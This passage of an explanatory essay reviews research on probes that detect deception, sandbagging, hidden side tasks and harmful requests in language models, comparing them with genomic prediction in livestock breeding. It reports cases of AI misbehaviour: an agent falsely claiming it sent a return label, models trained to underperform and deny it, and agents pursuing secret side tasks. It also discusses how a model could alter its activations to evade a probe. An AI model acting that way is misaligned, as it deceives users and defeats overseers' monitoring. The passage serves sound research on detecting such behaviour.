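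However, a linear formula based on the counts explained only about 17% of the variation in the activations, so the activations were not just the counts in another form. For another model, NTv3, adding the activations improved results on 46 tasks. Civale and colleagues also shuffled the DNA while keeping every six-letter count the same. This made classifiers trained on NTv3's activations less accurate, so those activations contained useful information about the order of the letters. None of the tasks involved reconstructing the tree of life, so the dispute over Evo 2 remains open. But the comparison is a good one, and breeders make a similar one when they ask how much a DNA test adds to the average of the parents' breeding values.

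Even if a probe predicted better than the letter counts, that would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don't reliably exploit it* (2026) examined a protein model that takes many related sequences as input and gives each one a weight. In some layers, the weights explained more than 60% of the variation in evolutionary distance from the protein of interest. But giving every sequence the same weight often improved the model's predictions of which parts of the protein touch each other.

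## How well do probes predict, and where do they fail?

Linear probes are often nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on. On other data they are much less reliable, and sometimes worse than guessing. Larger training sets and more complex probes have recently narrowed the gap, but researchers who study deception are often unsure whether the labels in their tests are correct.

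### From a good ranking to a working alarm

A much-copied deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, who used Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, explains the method. The model reads each of a set of simple factual statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher trains the probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction the model received, leaving out the activations for the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply check whether the statement is true.

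Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that has used inside information and must report to its boss. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, known as sandbagging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on such held-out deception.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but anyone using the probe must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for a threshold that would flag 1% of honest answers, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026), and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens,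 but the code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across all the ordinary answers used for calibration. With a threshold based on whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The AUROC could not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

In principle, a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss every deceptive answer when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose 1.5% of honest answers score higher than every deceptive answer, and all the other honest answers score lower. The AUROC is 0.985, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest answers catches none of the deceptive ones.

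In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and then report to the user. They ran the agents' transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. On 332 runs by Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with a false claim. It caught 21 when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all 37 when it flagged 5%.

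### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests, using short prompts, then tested them on requests placed before, after or between large amounts of computer code. Ordinary prompts in the long test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

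Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a short attack request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that each score +2, and harmless code scores −1 per token. If the request is inside a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1, about the same as for harmless code alone.

An attention probe instead computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, so it can give suspicious tokens more weight. It still missed 88% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax probes, which use only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights. These caught nearly every long attack but also raised more false alarms, because a very long prompt contains many harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. The design they selected averages within windows of ten tokens and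 uses the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

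Training on long prompts also worked well, but it required 22 times the resources. The redesigned probes are small neural networks, so they are less simple than a weighted sum.

Other changes in the input were harder to handle. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to judge the text, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues then used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Google drew on these findings when it added probes against cyberattacks to the public versions of Gemini.

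### One probe for many kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested how well the honest-or-deceptive method works across different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

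They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten data sets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each data set | 0.797 |

A single better probe therefore gained 0.032, and matching probes to data sets gained 0.108. The second figure probably overstates the gain to expect on new data, because each winner was chosen after its test results were known, and the best of 16 probes will look good partly by luck. A fairer test used new scenarios generated for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the top three in only eight. A user who knows what kind of deception to expect can probably do better than the original probe, but the matching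 probe may not be the best one.

The original probe's scores ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model had been told to lie, to 0.374, on a data set in which a role pressures the model to lie. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

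Probes trained and tested on the same data set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. The activations for those nine therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but probes trained on one data set often failed on another.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for probe weights that would carry over to new data sets. They trained probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B, which reached AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading data sets and 0.606 on a sandbagging one. They then split the training activations into principal components, which are patterns of variation like the eigenvectors that breeders extract from G. Using some labelled test examples to choose among the first 100 components, they found sets of 8 to 15 on which a probe trained only on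 role-play did nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. An ordinary role-play probe put its largest weights mostly on other components.

Choosing components this way requires labels from the new setting, which users normally lack. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and to judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 best-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading data set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

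Testing probes on examples like their training data cannot show which probe's weights will carry over to different data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but on the same set of new trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

### What the probes detect instead

Probes often detect the style of a data set. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same data sets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests.

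A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100% in the combinations the team tested. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

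The threshold may explain some of the sharp drop in accuracy on unfamiliar requests. Those test sets contain only harmful requests, so a probe that scores them all slightly lower than familiar ones can miss every one, even if it would still rank them above harmless requests. The bread example is harder to explain this way, because the probes flagged harmless text that had the form of a harmful request.

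Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied whether a model has separate internal states for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each in deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been identifying the benchmark instead. When they used regression to remove the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

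The paper's title claims more than this control can establish. The benchmark and the type of reasoning coincide exactly, so linearly removing one also removes any average difference due to the other. Even a probe that detected deduction would have fallen to chance. The same problem arises with the cattle family that all live on one good farm, where no adjustment can separate the effect of the genes from the effect of the farm.

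Sahoo and colleagues also shifted the model's activations from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another. The effect on the model's answers was not significantly different from that of shifts in random directions. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time, by a rough measure of similarity. These results do not support the idea of separate reasoning states, but a sound test would need all three types in the same format.

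Sometimes the text openly reveals the behaviour a probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.38. On models trained to behave in these ways without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on the unfiltered text, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. Another language model can also find evidence that is in the text, although a probe takes much less compute to run.

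### Lies that the text does not reveal

Probes would be most valuable for lies that nobody could spot by reading. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by four open models. The model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. A probe reading layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well but caught none at the benchmark's 1% false-alarm threshold.

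Almost all of these lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." To separate them, they took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and used the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This worked on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. None of the six detectors they evaluated across the benchmark caught half the lies on any model at a 1% false-alarm rate.

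Lies that a model learns in training are also harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. The detectors generally did better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models, of a kind known as "model organisms", to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Between the two tests, it fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "did you lie?".

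Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so their scores retained some information that their thresholds did not capture. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, each labelled by whether it contained a falsehood. They trained simple probes and more complex ones that combine several layers and many tokens, then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

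The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out. Simple linear probes, averaged over several layers, came close to the complex ones on most large models, but on Kimi K3 their AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the complex ones.

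The comparison may favour the probes, because the language models were not given the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), while the agent's activations may reflect it. But Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the steps before an agent began its side task as negatives, so a probe that only detected the secret instruction would have raised many false alarms.

They also tested seven types of model organism from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Their complex probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight, far better than the near-chance results Cooney and colleagues reported for older methods. But asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two replies worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking a good follow-up question.

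Genomic predictions also lose accuracy as animals become more distantly related to the reference population, but the decline is usually gradual and breeders can measure the distance. Nobody has a comparable measure for probes, and a probe that detects one kind of lie almost perfectly can do worse than chance on another.

### Why a deception label is weaker than a milk record

A milk record is noisy, but it measures the trait itself. Whether a model's statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which nobody can measure directly, and whether it is strategic deception also depends on the model's goal. If a data set labels role-play as deception, adding thousands of examples labeled the same way will only make the probe better at detecting role-play.

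The problem is smaller for some other properties. Cybersecurity experts can read a prompt and label whether it asks for help with an attack, as they did for many of Google's training prompts.

The easiest way to get examples of deception is to tell the model to lie or put it in a situation where lying makes sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how uncertain the resulting labels are. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own posture and facial expression as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to mislead anyone.

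A second method is to ask the model a question in a neutral setting, then label its answer under pressure a lie if it contradicts the first. This assumes that the pressure doesn't change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. In another test, Gemma gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses after the user mentioned building a bioweapon. It then said that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which makes this a doubtful example of deception.

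Researchers can also train a model to lie, but it may learn only to give wrong answers on cue. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no view about what Alice will believe. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. For their own models, they looked for signs of the belief in other tasks. One model had learned that the user was female and denied knowing it, but used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. These checks are somewhat circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The models that pass may therefore be the ones whose lies are easiest to detect.

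Labels are more reliable when the evidence for them is outside the model. In *AgentDecept*, one agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the label. Zhang and colleagues can show from the record of the agent's actions that this report was false. They used another language model to label misleading reports, and they make no claim about intent.

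Most of the training labels in *Telling FIBS* come from contradictions within a transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using Claude Fable 5's judgement as the standard. The labels cover only false statements, so a probe trained on them has no examples of an agent misleading people with true statements.

When a probe disagrees with a label that says a model is lying about a hidden goal, it is hard to tell which is wrong. On a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it, the complex probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked, so its denials may be honest. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But a researcher could defend almost any failed probe by saying that the model did not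 believe what the label assumed. A breeder has no similar way to defend a prediction for a bull that disagrees with the milk records of hundreds of his daughters.

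## Does mechanistic understanding of an AI model do better than a probe?

So far, mechanistic methods have not predicted AI models' behavior better than simple probes have, and in several direct comparisons they did worse. But they can test what a model would do if one of its parts were different. A probe can't, because its weights indicate only which activations correlate with a property.

### Changing a network to see what it uses

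Researchers test a component by altering it while the model runs. In ablation, they run a prompt and note the answer, then run it again with the component removed, for example by setting its activations to zero. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered activations. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that component. If it doesn't, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may do the same job.

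Activation patching copies some of a model's activations from its run on one prompt into the same place in its run on another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the output to "Rome", those activations carried the information that the later layers used to determine the city. Repeating this at different layers and tokens shows where the model holds that information at each stage.

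Steering changes a model's activations while it writes by adding a direction, which is a list with one number for each activation. A researcher might subtract the average activations for rude text from the average for polite text, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and see whether the model's writing becomes more polite. If the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent. A careful researcher also tries random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance can change an answer.

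A direction can predict a property without being one the model uses. Suppose one activation is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and a second activation always has the same value, but the later layers use only the first. Because the two activations are identical, ridge regression gives each a weight of 0.5, as it did with the copied markers, and every true statement scores 1. Setting either activation to zero lowers that score to 0.5, but only removing the first affects the model's answer.

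Real probes can be ambiguous in a similar way. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze-solving network were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions changed from one random seed to another. Accuracy alone could not show which direction, if any, the network used.

### Splitting activations into features

Single activations are awkward units for these tests because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that looks for better units. It rewrites a layer's activations, h, as

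h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current token. The constant b is the same for every token. Training needs no labels and minimises the error in rebuilding h while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "mentions of living rooms".

Researchers can also use an SAE to split a probe's score into contributions from individual features. The score, w′h, is approximately Σ fᵢ(w′dᵢ) plus a constant, so w′dᵢ measures how much weight the probe gives to feature i.

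Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe reads with the features a model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions and decomposed an existing truth probe into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and then by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

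They then ablated features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's score changed about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

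The shared features were likely to do well, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The small effect of features with large probe weights is more informative. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the rankings, at 12% against 8.5%. When removing the shared features changed an answer, it was almost always from "True" to "False", whatever the correct answer was, so removing them did not make the model honest.

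### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that uses only a few of them should ignore irrelevant patterns and generalize better to new data. This is similar to the reasoning behind BayesB, which assumes that most markers have no effect.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test result. They did not help when there were few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. When labels were wrong or the test data was altered, ordinary logistic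 probes did better on average.

One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it mostly detected English words rather than the concept its name suggested.

Much of the apparent benefit of SAE probes came from using more of the text. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of data sets. On a sample of 60 data sets, SAE probes that used each feature's highest value across all the tokens beat them 19.6% of the time. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use all the tokens, through an attention probe.

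In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the single task of detecting harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on other data sets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to put it in capitals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

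Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations did 0.048 worse on the new data than one trained on the originals. Harmful intent also might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped much.

The probe's near-perfect result contrasts with the failures on harmful requests described in the previous section. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues had cleaned their data with the help of SAEs. They noticed that one of the SAE features best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before training the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also used an SAE to find a flaw in one of their data sets, where AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full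 stop. They then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw, because it scored highest on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

A study at OpenAI was more favourable to SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an SAE with 512,000 features on a version of GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes that pooled features across tokens generally beat ordinary probes on the last token, though not for sentiment. They generalised less well in two of four tests on a different kind of text. The comparison did not include an attention probe, so some of the advantage may again have come from pooling.

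When there is computing power to spare, they recommend a simpler method: add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and train an ordinary probe on the last token. This method needed the fewest labelled examples and carried over well to new kinds of text. The question probably causes the model to gather the relevant information at that token, so the researcher doesn't have to find it elsewhere.

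These results count against SAEs more than against mechanistic work in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used neurons instead of SAE features to trace its computations.

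### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps a model takes from prompt to answer, which a list of features does not explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million sparse features to imitate how the network's MLP layers, which process each token, transform activations. An SAE only describes a layer's activations. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the answer, and removed the weak connections. They then tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model.

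One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These interventions showed that the answer depended on the "Texas" features, which a probe could not have shown even if it had detected Texas in the activations.

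Given the first line of a rhyming poem, ending with "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green", taken from another poem, at different tokens in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

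A probe at the line break might also have predicted the final word, but only if someone had already suspected that the model planned ahead and known where to look.

These accounts are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, because it takes them as given. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand one of these circuits, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

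Circuit tracing can also show what a probe is detecting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, drew two graphs for each prompt, one of the features behind a probe's score and one of the features behind the model's next word. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. These are the results for a probe that detects toxic language in Gemma 2 2B:

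| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prompts where the next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model recognises toxic language and chooses its words through largely separate mechanisms. Predicting the next word is a weak test of this, because the right word often does not depend on whether the text is toxic. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness. On a small Llama model, removing the features behind the truthfulness probe left its score unchanged.

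The graphs were more useful for explaining what the probes detected. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The sentiment probe's most informative feature responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected the subject rather than the opinion. A user who knew this would expect the probe to do worse on other subjects.

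### Between a probe and a full explanation

Some methods explain more than a probe without tracing a whole circuit. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, without losing performance on the task. These ten are best understood as activation vectors, each from a different input, because the description still holds after a linear transformation of all the activations. This resembles the form of GBLUP that weights animals instead of markers. Ten examples are easier to inspect than thousands of weights, but they do not show what the model uses.

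The same method helps explain why a probe trained on one version of a model can fail on a later version. In some cases, part of the change from further training was a simple transformation of the activations, so the information was still there but the probe's old weights no longer fitted it.

Another method compares a model before and after fine-tuning (further training). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. It averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens and uses the model itself to convert these averages into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Steering the model with the same difference made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

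The researchers gave this information to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying details. A probe would have been little help, because nobody had labelled examples of the unknown behaviour. However, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal, so the method may work much worse on models with broader training.

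Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and it beat probes at tasks such as recovering hidden instructions. Recent tests of such tools have been less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from AI models and measured how often each one still occurred after they edited the prompt. They then asked an AI agent to predict from the transcript whether an edit would change the behaviour. Giving the agent any one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including an SAE, did not improve its predictions.

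The tools helped in some cases, such as when one described a model as generating a random number between two limits, which helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused a coding mistake. In other cases the output misled the agent or missed the point. It usually described the suspected cause and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never showed whether one led to the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may be more useful for complex ones. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, including those in Anthropic's own safety reports.

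*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result from AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Investigating agents did better with tools that only exchanged messages with a model than with tools that read its activations. The paper also cites evidence that a test model's training strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret it, which may be why reading activations worked so well on the 33 narrowly trained models.

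### Why the parallel with breeding may not hold

The SAE results resemble those for causal variants, which raised accuracy by less than 0.01 when researchers simply added them to the markers of simulated livestock. In both cases, the simple predictor already had most of the useful information. Sequence data can at least contain causal variants that a chip misses, but an SAE calculates its features from the same activations that the probe reads. It therefore cannot add information and can help only by leading to better weights.

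The breeding simulations also suggest that a complete list of causes improves prediction much more than a partial one. Predictions were almost perfect with 100 causal variants and no other markers. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in a language model, so the SAE tests do not show how well a probe would work with the right features.

A probe may have to withstand deliberate deception, but a breeding value does not, because a bull cannot change his markers. A model's activations can change if developers train it to score low on a probe, or if users search for prompts that avoid detection. In the example with two activations, training could push the second one to −1 for true statements. The probe's score would then fall from 1 to 0, while the model's answer stayed the same. Doing this to the first activation would change the answer too. A monitor that reads only what the behaviour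 depends on should therefore be harder to fool.

The 2025 comparisons did not test this advantage. The jailbreaks in the DeepMind study targeted the model's refusals, not the probe, and none of the three studies trained a model to evade detection.

A partial account of the mechanism may not provide much protection. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas". A monitor that watched only the "Texas" features could miss an answer that came through the shortcut. Tillman and Mossing warn that methods that question the model could signal a deceptive model to hide what it is doing. A plain probe gives no such signal, because it reads activations the model has already produced.

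## How much trust does an uninterpreted predictor deserve?

An uninterpreted predictor can deserve a lot of trust for one use and very little for another. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly argued about the more general question of whether good results are enough to justify relying on a predictor without understanding how it works.

### The case for a track record

Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Wrong explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. When causes are this poorly understood, a careful test of whether something works can be a better guide than a theory about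 why it should.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a similar position, called computational reliabilism, about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. They argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso makes another good cup more likely if the machine is reliable, but is just luck if it isn't. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

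People who use an uninterpreted predictor still need evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources: tests against theory and measurements, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement. For agreement, they give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole regional populations, that closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak. Agreement between GBLUP and BayesB is weaker evidence, because both learn from the same records and would repeat any errors in them.

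In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a reliable method must fit with established science and stand up to criticism from other researchers, as well as produce good test results. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its AUROC was 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that these results still give nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account.

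Genomic prediction does well by this standard, because the laws of inheritance explain why relatives should resemble each other in milk yield. Deception probes have much less theory behind them. No established theory predicts that all kinds of lies will leave the same pattern in a network's activations, and test results so far suggest that they don't.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) argues that reliabilism is hard to apply in practice. It implies that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should defer to whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is. The system may do better than doctors across a country but worse in one town or for one group of patients, and no level of comparison is obviously the right one. Deception probes have the same problem, since a probe can be nearly perfect on one data set and worse than chance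 on another.

### The case for interpretable models

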